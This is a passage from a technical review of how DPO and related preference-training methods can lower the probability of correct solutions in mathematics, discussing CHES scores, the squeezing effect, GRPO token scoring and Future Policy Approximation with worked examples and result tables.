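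On MATH problems, the full method reduced the number of wrong substitutions and missing terms, while standard DPO did not. The edited pairs seem to account for this difference, as we would expect if long solutions dilute the signal from small errors, although the edits deliberately targeted those kinds of error. More edits didn't always help. Qwen2-7B did best with one edited step per problem, and its accuracy fell on both benchmarks as the number increased.

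Neither experiment tested the case that is most harmful according to the theorem. Both compared single steps, so the shared text after an error could be no longer than the rest of the step. A better test would put a wrong number early in a full solution, keep as much of the later text identical as possible, and compare the results with those from pairs that stop right after the error. Measuring accuracy as well as the probability of the correct solutions would show whether a drop in that probability affects accuracy.

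## Can harmful pairs be identified before training?

The simplest remedy would be to leave out pairs that make their chosen responses less likely, if a developer could identify them before training. Edit distance seems a poor way to find them because it ignores where two solutions differ. Razin and colleagues looked for a better measure in the numbers a model computes as it processes the two responses. They started with one-token answers, where text shared by the two responses can't explain a drop in likelihood.

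### One prompt and one token

Each prompt in these experiments contained a statement, and the model responded with a single token indicating agreement or disagreement. Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to one randomly selected prompt per run. The table shows the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

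| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Before | After largest fall | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
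| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |

The largest fall in probability was also one of the least harmful. Llama-3-8B almost stopped producing the token "Yes", but the tokens with notable gains were the same word in lower case or with a leading space. Probability moved to opposite answers when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, as with "No" and "Never" in the earlier example.

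Razin and colleagues found similar falls without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO, another preference loss.

### Why does one theorem predict a rise?

These results seem to contradict Yuan and colleagues' theorem that DPO on a one-token pair always makes the chosen token more likely. The two groups made different assumptions about which parts of the model can change during training.

To predict the next token, a language model first converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$. Its final layer stores another list for each token $z$ in the vocabulary, the token's unembedding $W_z$. The inner product of the two lists is the token's logit. Yuan and colleagues let training change the unembeddings but froze the hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues let both change. In their analysis, one small DPO step changes the chosen token's log-probability, in units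 of the step weight $C$, by

$$\Delta\log p_w\approx(1-p_w+p_l)\,\|h\|^2+\Big\langle W_w-\sum_z p_zW_z,\;W_w-W_l\Big\rangle$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. The first term comes from changing the unembeddings and is never negative. It is the gain that "56" made over "54" in the pen example, multiplied by $\|h\|^2$. With a frozen hidden embedding it is the only term, so the chosen token can't lose probability. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that the model spreads its probability evenly over several tokens, but Razin and colleagues proved the same result without that assumption.

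The second term comes from moving the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w-W_l$, away from the rejected token and towards the chosen one. This also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction. Suppose a model has only three tokens and its hidden embedding is (0, 1):

| Token | Unembedding | Starting probability | Change with $h$ frozen | Change with $h$ trained too |
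|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−3, 2) | 0.867 | +0.15 | −0.63 |
| Never (rejected) | (−6, −2) | 0.016 | −1.85 | −27.6 |
| Yes | (3, 0) | 0.117 | −0.85 | +8.4 |

The last two columns give changes in log-probability in units of $C$. When the hidden embedding can move, it moves in the direction (3, 4). The inner product of that direction with the unembedding of "Yes" is 9, compared with −1 for "No", so "Yes" gains probability and "No" loses it. "Never" loses far more than "No", so the margin between them still grows. Unembeddings tend to reflect meaning, which would explain why training a model to prefer one negative answer over another can make it answer "Yes".

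Ordinary fine-tuning changes hidden embeddings, so Razin and colleagues' setup is closer to practice. But it still simplifies by treating each text's hidden embedding as a separate set of adjustable numbers, while a real network computes all of them from shared parameters. The second term also doesn't always dominate. In Yuan and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, for example, the one-token label "Positive" became more likely.

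### The CHES score

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every position, and all positions use the same unembeddings. Lowering the probability of a rejected token therefore also changes the predictions at positions in the chosen response, and the effect is stronger where the hidden embeddings are more alike. Razin and colleagues derived an expression that adds up these effects over every pair of positions. Each term is the inner product of the two hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions at those positions.

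Most of these coefficients were positive in the models and chat datasets they examined, so they replaced all of them with 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score's formula has the same form as the condition under which gradient entanglement lowers that probability, but it uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. Hidden embeddings take much less compute to obtain because they require only one forward pass per response.

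As a two-dimensional toy example, suppose the chosen response has two tokens, with hidden embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1). These sum to (2, 1), whose squared norm is 5. The table compares the chosen response with two possible rejected responses. All three responses begin with the embedding (1, 0) because the model has read only the prompt when it predicts the first token.

| Rejected response | Hidden embeddings | Sum | CHES | Length-normalized CHES |
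|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar and longer | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 8 − 5 = 3 | 0.08 |
| Less similar | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 − 5 = −2 | −0.50 |

The last column uses the average hidden embedding of each response instead of the sum. With this change, the first rejected response scores only slightly above zero, so most of its high CHES score came from its extra token. Length also affects the score in real data. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so each extra rejected token usually raises the score. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs and the shorter one in low-scoring pairs.

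This fits the earlier argument that longer rejected responses have larger gradients and so have a larger effect on the chosen response's probability. But it also makes it unclear how much CHES adds to a simple comparison of lengths.

### CHES against edit distance

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two chat datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, for each of three models. From each ranking they took five sets of 512 pairs: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then ran DPO on each set separately and measured the change in the average log-probability of its chosen responses.

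On UltraFeedback, ranking the sets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement for every model. Chosen responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring sets and much less likely in the highest-scoring ones. When Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, chosen responses became more likely in almost every set, and the few decreases were small. Ranking by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings worked no better.

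The result is strong evidence that CHES can find displacement in chat data. But the result averages over the 512 pairs in each set, so it doesn't show how reliably the score classifies a single pair. Comparing sets with matched response lengths would show whether the score also detects similarity that length doesn't explain.

Razin and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback is weaker evidence against the edit-distance account of mathematics data. UltraFeedback's responses come from different models, so even its most similar pairs probably differ by much more than two copies of a solution with one digit changed. Razin and colleagues accept that small edit distances caused displacement in Pal's controlled experiments. Their test shows that edit distance is a poor way to sort ordinary chat pairs, but it doesn't settle what happens when a long identical passage follows an early mistake.

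### Filtering refusals and chat data

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model and marked refusals as better. In more than 70% of cases both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Displacement during training caused the refusal rate on the training requests to fall from 74.4% to 33.4%.

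Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores prevented the fall. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the fall returned when more pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did.

The filter may have worked mainly by choosing better comparisons. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each. A developer could have kept the mixed pairs by using the labels, without calculating any scores. Correctness pairs already contrast a correct answer with an incorrect one, so filtering mathematics data would have to improve on pairs that express a clear preference.

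Filtering did not help in a later test on general chat data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports training Llama-3-8B on the 90% of UltraFeedback that remained after filtering by CHES. The model scored 8.13 and 13.91 on two measures of alignment, compared with 9.37 and 16.77 after standard DPO. Calculating the CHES scores took about 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The study proposes keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently, so its researchers had little reason to look for the best filtering threshold. Still, the result shows that removing pairs likely to cause displacement can also remove useful ones.

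### Would CHES work on correctness pairs?

Two solutions that differ by one small error have nearly the same hidden embeddings, so $\langle H_w,H_l\rangle$ is close to $\|H_w\|^2$ and their CHES score is close to zero. The original score would rank such a pair well below a pair with a much longer rejected solution. But the length-normalized version would probably rank it near the top, because when the average hidden embeddings of two responses have equal norms, the normalized score can't exceed zero and reaches zero only if the averages are identical.

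A normalized filter might therefore discard most pairs with small edits, including useful ones like the edited-step pairs in Xu, Yu and colleagues' experiments.

Replacing all the coefficients with 1 is also riskier for mathematics. Suppose that at one position in each response, only two tokens are possible and the same token comes next. If the model gives that token probabilities $p$ and $q$, the coefficient is $2(1-p)(1-q)$, which is 0.5 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0002 when both are 0.99. A predictable token in a formula should therefore barely affect the total, yet CHES gives it the same weight as an uncertain one. Where the pen solutions diverge, with probabilities of 0.5 for "56" and 0.4 for "54", the coefficient is about −0.5. Lowering the probability of "54" there helps raise the probability of "56", but CHES scores this as harmful.

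CHES also scores each pair in isolation, so it misses interference between pairs. Razin and colleagues show that this interference can happen even when the pairs don't contradict each other.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning on mathematics

The closest test on mathematics uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several solutions to each problem, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. When the reward depends only on correctness, it in effect compares a group of correct solutions with a group of wrong ones. Unlike most DPO runs, GRPO samples new solutions during training.

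Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, sampled eight solutions per problem and kept the problems that had both correct and wrong solutions. For each problem, they applied one GRPO update to the original model and measured how much the log-probability of the correct solutions changed. Some correct solutions became only slightly more likely, and others became less likely. In these cases, the wrong solutions were often nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format.

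They then tried to predict which problems would be affected, using a score that extends CHES to groups and keeps the coefficients. In a set of 57 competition problems, the 10 highest-scoring problems included 5 of the 10 whose correct solutions gained least. In a set of 47 MATH problems, the 10 highest-scoring included 6 of the 10 that gained least. Random rankings would find about 2 in each set. If the rankings were independent, matches at least this good would occur about 1% of the time in the first set and 0.3% in the second. The score therefore seems to predict which math problems are affected better than chance, although it missed about half of the worst cases.

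### Which tokens do the harm?

A score for an entire pair can't separate a wrong solution's mistake from its correct steps. Deng and colleagues therefore also scored each token in a wrong solution by its estimated effect on all the correct solutions to the same problem. In one problem, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong solution listed the primes correctly but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers, so it answered 8 instead of 9. Many of its high-scoring tokens were in correct parts of the reasoning, including "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

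Removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens made correct solutions gain more probability after one update. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less, so the score identified tokens that matter. Deng and colleagues then reduced the penalty on high-scoring tokens throughout training. The table gives average percent accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with token scores | Change in average | Change on MATH-500 |
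|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7 | 12.7 | +0.9 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0 | 28.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training data | 37.8 | 39.6 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | 36.3 | +2.4 | −1.0 |

All five averages rose, which is some evidence of a real benefit, but each average gives small tests as much weight as large ones. The 3B model's average rose because of one more correct answer on the 30 AIME problems and a 12.5-point gain on AMC, another competition test, which the reported scores suggest had only 40 problems. Its combined change on the other three tests was negative. Every change on MATH-500 is smaller than one standard error of the difference, if we treat the two scores as independent.

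Removing the penalty from every wrong solution lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average by 1.3 points compared with ordinary GRPO. Penalizing wrong solutions therefore seems to have helped overall, which is a reason to try reducing the penalty on particular tokens before discarding whole solutions.

Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), also describes a token-level influence score for GRPO. It compares each mathematics problem's average score with the displacement observed on that problem, and concludes that the score is an effective way to find likely problems before fine-tuning and takes little compute. Ren is one of Deng's coauthors and the thesis uses the same odd-primes problem, so this is probably not independent confirmation. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use search tools. It finds that wrong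 responses do more harm to correct ones when their hidden embeddings are similar and when the model already assigns the wrong response a low probability. CHES accounts only for the similarity of the embeddings.

These experiments support using scores to predict displacement, but they don't show that filtering correctness pairs restores the accuracy lost under standard DPO. Razin and colleagues measured probabilities and refusals, and Deng and colleagues changed the weights of tokens in a different training method. A direct test would take a model that loses accuracy under standard DPO, such as Llama-3-8B-SFT in Xu, Mao and colleagues' experiment, and compare training on the lowest-scoring half of the pairs with training on a random half of similar length. If only the filtered half preserved accuracy, that would show that the score identifies pairs that damage reasoning. If both halves preserved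 it, the simpler explanation would be that the model trained on fewer pairs.

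## Where does the probability go when wrong solutions are pushed down?

When DPO makes a wrong solution less likely, the loss doesn't specify which other responses gain the lost probability. Much of it can go to tokens that were already the most likely instead of to the correct solution, even if those tokens appear in neither solution. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains it by working through a single training step.

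### One step on one token

Suppose a model can write one of four tokens next, A, B, C or D, and D begins a wrong solution. Training pushes D down by reversing the step that SFT would take to push it up. If the step has size $s$ and acts directly on the logits, they change by

$$\Delta z_D=-s(1-p_D),\qquad \Delta z_i=+s\,p_i\ \text{ for every other token } i$$

The step lowers D's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability. The table shows the result of a step of size 2 that pushes D down, and of the same step pushing A down instead.

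| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.752 | 0.289 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.206 | 0.585 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.041 | 0.115 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.011 |

When D is the target, A's probability rises by 0.152, even though D's probability was only 0.01. Almost all of this gain comes from B and C, which the step does not target. Their logits rise by 0.6 and 0.18, but A's rises by 1.2, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

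For a small step, a token other than the target gains probability only if

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_{\text{target}}$$

When D is the target, the threshold is 0.448, and only A exceeds it, so only A gains. When A is the target, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. Pushing down a likely token frees a lot of probability for the alternatives, while pushing down an unlikely one frees little and mostly raises the probability of the model's first choice.

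If B begins the correct solution, penalizing D has cut B's probability by almost a third. Greedy decoding picks A before and after the step, but a model that samples will now start with B less often. This does no harm if A also leads to a correct solution, but if A leads to a different mistake, the model is now more likely to make it.

Another reason unlikely rejected solutions make the effect worse is that the push on the target's logit, $s(1-p)$, is strongest when the token is already improbable. SFT's upward push has the same factor, but it fades as training makes the token more likely. Off-policy rejected solutions, which a different model wrote, tend to contain more tokens to which the model in training assigns low probability.

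DPO's weighting does little to prevent squeezing at first. The weight depends on how much the probabilities of the two responses have changed since training began, so an initially improbable wrong solution starts with the same weight of 0.5 as a likely one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which examines models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives" and argues that DPO's weighting often fails to suppress their gradients.

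### Why the chosen response does not cancel the effect

DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If B were the chosen token and D the rejected one in the same context, the two pushes would cancel on the logits of A and C, and B's probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.76. Ren accepts that the squeezing effect disappears in this case.

But the two responses share the same context only until they first differ, which may happen within a sentence or two. Each later token of the wrong solution follows text that doesn't occur in the correct one, so training pushes that token's probability down without pushing up a token from the correct solution in the same context.

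Ren tested this with a tiny model that had a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicted each token from the one before it. The chosen and rejected sequences were random, so the model had nothing meaningful to learn. Upward pushes alone made its predictions flatter. When Ren added downward pushes of equal strength, the predictions became noticeably more peaked.

The squeeze can also lower the probability of correct solutions in other pairs, through the interference described earlier. Pushing down one wrong solution may have little effect on an unrelated correct one, but the effects of pushing down thousands can add up.

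The calculation assumes that training changes only the final layer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplification and defends it by noting that several of the predicted phenomena also appear in real fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues let the hidden embeddings change too, and in their analysis the probability can go to a token with the opposite meaning, even if it was not the most likely token. Both effects could occur in a real network.

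### Experiments with chat models

Ren's thesis also reports tests on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 examples from a chat dataset, first with SFT and then with DPO. During DPO, most of the responses Ren tracked lost probability much faster than they had during SFT at the same learning rate. Even random text unrelated to the training data became less likely.

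To find out where the probability went, Ren looked at the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. These tokens consistently gained probability during DPO, as the squeezing effect predicts. They also gained when the preceding text was random. This shows that the predictions became more peaked, but not that the model's answers got worse, because the top tokens don't necessarily form a sensible response when strung together.

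In a second experiment, Ren tested whether unlikely rejected responses were responsible. He applied SFT to both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, which made the rejected ones more likely. Other responses then lost probability more slowly. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained in the usual way 47% of the time before DPO and 65% to 69% of the time after two to six passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figure rose from 47% to between 52% and 60%.

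This supports the explanation for chat, but the remedy is less attractive for mathematics because it would first train the model to write wrong solutions. Ren considers the remedy generally safe when the rejected response is only slightly worse than the chosen one.

### The three properties of DPO

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe a similar decline over a longer period of training. They name three properties of DPO:

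- **Drastic drop:** the rejected response's probability changes much faster than the chosen one's.
- **Degradation:** training gradually stops improving the chosen response and only suppresses the rejected one.
- **Dispersion:** both responses lose probability, which goes to responses outside the training data.

Their argument starts from the DPO loss written in terms of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\log\left[1+\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

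If the chosen response is 1,000 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 1,000 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected probability as to the same change in the chosen probability. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the loss's sensitivity to it grows without limit (for $\beta<1$), while its sensitivity to the chosen probability falls to zero.

This overstates the imbalance, because training adjusts the model's parameters, not its probabilities directly. The loss is equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of both responses, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens have the same scale. A smaller imbalance remains because the push on a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If a chosen token has a probability of 0.95 and a rejected one has 0.05, the push on the rejected token's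 logit is 19 times as strong.

Yan and colleagues first demonstrated the three properties in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. The chosen responses gained probability at first but later lost it, and two responses that never appeared in the training pairs gained probability. They trained the toy network for up to 2,000 passes through its data, while DPO on a language model often makes only one, and they say that the toy model amplifies the effects.

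They then trained two Baichuan2 models on pairs of solutions to MATH problems, varying who wrote the chosen and rejected solutions. The dataset's own solutions and those from a Qwen 7B model were off-policy. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 graded as correct on 2,000 MATH problems and on SuperCLUE-Math, a test of 1,072 problems.

| Chosen solutions from | Rejected solutions from | 13B: MATH | 13B: SuperCLUE | 33B: MATH | 33B: SuperCLUE |
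|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.2 | 58.8 | 36.5 | 84.4 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 14.4 | 64.6 | 37.5 | 86.6 |
| MATH dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 9.2 | 61.8 | 36.6 | 79.0 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 12.8 | 57.0 | 37.3 | 84.9 |
| MATH dataset | Qwen | 9.3 | 52.9 | 38.1 | 85.8 |

The 13B model's SuperCLUE scores fit the squeezing account best. Replacing Baichuan's rejected solutions with Qwen's lowered accuracy by 7.6 points with one set of chosen solutions and 8.9 with the other. The same replacement had little effect on the 13B model's MATH scores; the set of chosen solutions mattered more there. For the 33B model, the replacement lowered SuperCLUE accuracy by 1.7 points in one comparison and raised it by 6.8 in the other. None of the 33B model's MATH scores differed from its starting score by much more than one standard error.

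The measured probabilities also don't fit the third property well. In both models, the chosen solutions became less likely when Baichuan2-33B had written both responses, which was the best setting in three of the four columns, and more likely in the other settings. However, the rejected solutions' probability fell most slowly in the best setting, which does fit the theory.

### Why does the push continue?

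Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO treats $\sigma(\beta m)$ as the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response. Suppose 80% of people prefer one summary to another, and the dataset contains their votes in that proportion. The average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m)=0.8$, which corresponds to a margin $m$ of 13.9 at $\beta=0.1$. If the margin grows beyond that, the loss on the other 20% of votes rises faster than the loss on the 80% falls, so training reduces the margin again.

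When preference labels come from checking final answers, the correct solution is always preferred to the wrong one. The target is therefore $\sigma(\beta m)=1$, which requires an infinite margin $m$ for any positive $\beta$. Reaching 0.99 takes a margin of 46 at $\beta=0.1$ and 9.2 at $\beta=0.5$, but a larger margin would still lower the loss. So although $\beta$ was supposed to limit drift from the reference model, it does not set a margin at which training would stop.

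Much of this margin has to come from making the wrong solution less likely. A correct solution that starts with a log-probability of −21 can gain at most 21, because log-probabilities can't exceed zero. For a margin of 46, the wrong solution must therefore lose at least 25, which makes it about 70 billion times less likely. As its tokens become less likely, each further push takes more probability from the alternatives to the most likely token.

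Many chat datasets also have only one label per pair, so the loss on each pair has no minimum either. But people label similar responses inconsistently, which limits how far the model can separate them. Labels conflict much less when they depend on whether an answer matches the answer key.

In practice, the push weakens as the margin grows. When $\sigma(\beta m)=0.99$, a pair has 2% of its starting weight. A short run with a low learning rate can also end long before the wrong solutions become extremely unlikely.

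### Weakening the push in advance

In the 2026 version of *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues try to weaken the push on wrong solutions before it does harm. They measured gradients on MATH solutions and on two collections of shorter texts. The gradients from preferred and dispreferred responses opposed each other much more strongly on MATH than on the shorter texts. Incorrect MATH solutions also had consistently larger gradients than correct ones, which makes a correct solution likely to lose probability.

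Oh and colleagues' method, Future Policy Approximation (FPA), modifies a simple form of offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of solutions. The simple version raises the probability of correct solutions and lowers that of wrong ones, weighting each solution by its average token probability (the geometric mean). The penalty on a wrong solution therefore shrinks as the solution becomes less likely. Oh and colleagues argue that the penalty shrinks too late, after the correct solutions have already been damaged.

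FPA bases the weight on a guess about the model's future probabilities. At each position, it extends the change in the logits since the start of training by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\hat\pi\;\propto\;\pi_\theta^{\,1+\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,-\lambda}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the probability of one has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. With $\lambda=2$, its predicted probability is 0.23. A wrong solution made up of such tokens would get a weight of 0.23 instead of 0.40.

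The guess was fairly accurate. Oh and colleagues extrapolated from a model after 5,000 training steps and compared the result with the same model after 20,000 steps. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 0.67, versus 12.69 without extrapolation.

Each of three models was trained on eight of its own solutions to every MATH training problem. The table gives average percent accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with each sampled answer scored separately.

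| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

In a longer run without FPA, the probability of both correct and incorrect solutions kept falling, and accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply after about 14,000 steps. With FPA, correct solutions kept much more of their probability and accuracy stayed fairly stable. This shows that penalizing wrong solutions for too long can severely damage a model's accuracy in mathematics, but the run without FPA did not use the DPO loss. In the main comparison, DPO's average was never below the starting model's.

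Oh and colleagues attribute most of FPA's benefit to the weaker penalty on wrong solutions. Their ablation on Qwen3-4B-Base only partly supports this. Applying the new weights only to wrong solutions added 1.6 points to the offline baseline, while applying them to both wrong and correct solutions added 5.5. When the weights were applied only to correct solutions, accuracy collapsed to 18.6%.

### Can pushing responses down be useful?

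In the 2026 version of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues object to using the one-step squeezing calculation to explain a whole training run. When they trained models only to avoid certain responses, the downward pushes steadily moved the models towards particular alternatives. But DPO also pushes preferred responses up, and the interaction may change the effect of the downward pushes as training continues.

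To separate the two, they treated the final model's answers to new prompts as the endpoint of training. They then calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether each kind of push moved the model towards or away from those answers. The models were Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, trained on UltraFeedback.

For Pythia, on prompts like those in the training data, the upward pushes accounted for most of the movement towards the model's final answers, and the downward pushes had no clear tendency to move it in that direction. On related prompts from a different dataset, the upward pushes at first moved the model towards its final answers while the downward pushes moved it away. These roles later reversed, and Qwen3 showed a similar reversal on the related prompts.

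Resistance to the final answers was not necessarily harmful. Removing either the downward pushes early in training or the upward pushes late in training made the model's chat answers win fewer comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that each kind of push keeps the other from going too far. They also suggest that the later effect of the downward pushes may help DPO generalize to unfamiliar prompts.

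The suggestion about generalization is the less certain of the two, because the final model's answers count as the destination of the probability whether or not they are good. The DPO experiments also used chat data, where a rejected response may be only slightly worse than the chosen one. Wang and colleagues propose a training schedule that gradually shifts emphasis from upward to downward pushes. This schedule improved chat win rates, but it is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing the downward pushes early does harm, unless reducing them works better than removing them completely.

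The mathematics results from Oh and colleagues give more direct evidence that wrong solutions can be useful. DPO scored 7.1 points higher than SFT on Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.7 points higher on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but 0.2 points lower on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In their offline reinforcement learning baseline, halving the penalty on every wrong solution lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 46.3% to 45.1%. Weakening the downward push throughout training may therefore prevent the model from learning as much from wrong solutions.

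## Does a falling likelihood of correct solutions explain the lost accuracy?

Several researchers blame DPO's losses in mathematics on likelihood displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists worse performance in mathematics and reasoning among the consequences of displacement. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) calls relative ranking unsuitable for reasoning. In its DPO runs, the reward for chosen responses stopped growing late in training, while the reward for rejected responses fell drastically.

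Most of the evidence for this explanation is that accuracy and the likelihood of correct solutions tend to fall in the same runs. But a mathematics problem with one correct answer can have a huge number of correct solutions, and a preference pair contains just one of them.

### One solution and all the others

The chance that a model solves a problem in one sampled attempt is the total probability of every solution that reaches the right answer:

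$$A(x)=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y\mid x)$$

The table below uses invented numbers for one problem, before and after DPO on one pair.

| Solutions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one in the pair | 1% | 0.01% |
| All other correct ones | 54% | 59.99% |
| The wrong one in the pair | 5% | 0.001% |
| All other wrong ones | 40% | 39.999% |
| **Total correct** | **55%** | **60%** |

The chosen solution has become a hundred times less likely, yet accuracy has risen by five points. The wrong solution has become 5,000 times less likely, so the loss with $\beta=0.1$ has fallen from 0.693 to 0.517. Razin and colleagues would call this displacement benign.

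Real solutions are far less likely than these. The 200-token solution in the first section had a probability of about seven in ten billion, so the model could stop producing it with no visible effect on accuracy. Displacement can explain the lost accuracy only if correct solutions outside the training pairs, including those to new problems, also become less likely and wrong ones take their place.

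### Why some decline is unavoidable

Suppose we sample responses from the reference model and measure how much more or less likely each one is under the trained model. Let $z_y$ be the ratio of response $y$'s probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The average change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log z_y\right]=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\log z_y=-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

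The last step is the definition of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with the ratio inverted. Since $\log z\le z-1$, the sum is at most $\sum_y(\pi_\theta-\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The average therefore can't be positive, and any training that changes the probabilities of these responses must lower their average log-probability, even if it improves the model.

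Correct responses can gain probability even when the average log-probability across responses falls. If a model has only one correct and one wrong response, and training moves their probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, the log-probabilities change by +0.47 and −0.92, an average of −0.22.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to argue that DPO should make chosen responses less likely. Developers often apply SFT to the chosen responses before DPO. If the reference model has learned to reproduce their distribution, the responses can be treated as samples from that model, and their average log-likelihood has to fall. When Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, the chosen responses became less likely if SFT came first. Without SFT, their reward stayed above zero.

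This argument doesn't carry over directly to correctness pairs. A model that solves 55% of problems writes wrong solutions 45% of the time, so its samples can't have the same distribution as a set of correct solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the KL argument as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response, but omits the condition about the reference model.

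We can get a more useful result by averaging over only the correct solutions that the reference model samples. If $A_{\text{ref}}$ and $A_\theta$ are the two models' chances of solving the problem, the average change in log-probability is

$$\log\frac{A_\theta}{A_{\text{ref}}}-D_{\text{correct}}$$

where $D_{\text{correct}}$ is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over correct solutions alone. The first term reflects the change in accuracy. The second reflects the movement of probability from some correct solutions to others, and it can only lower the average.

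Changes in accuracy contribute little to the total change in log-probability. An increase from 55% to 60% adds 0.09, and a fall by half subtracts only 0.69. If correct solutions to a problem lose 20 in log-probability on average and the model solves that problem half as often as before, over 19 of the 20 comes from probability shifting among correct solutions.

If the average change is positive, the model must have become more likely to solve the problem, because $D_{\text{correct}}$ can't be negative. But if the average is negative, accuracy could be better or worse. To use this test, a developer would need correct solutions that were sampled from the reference model but not used in training, since the model may have memorised the ones in its training pairs.

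### Falling likelihood and better answers in chat

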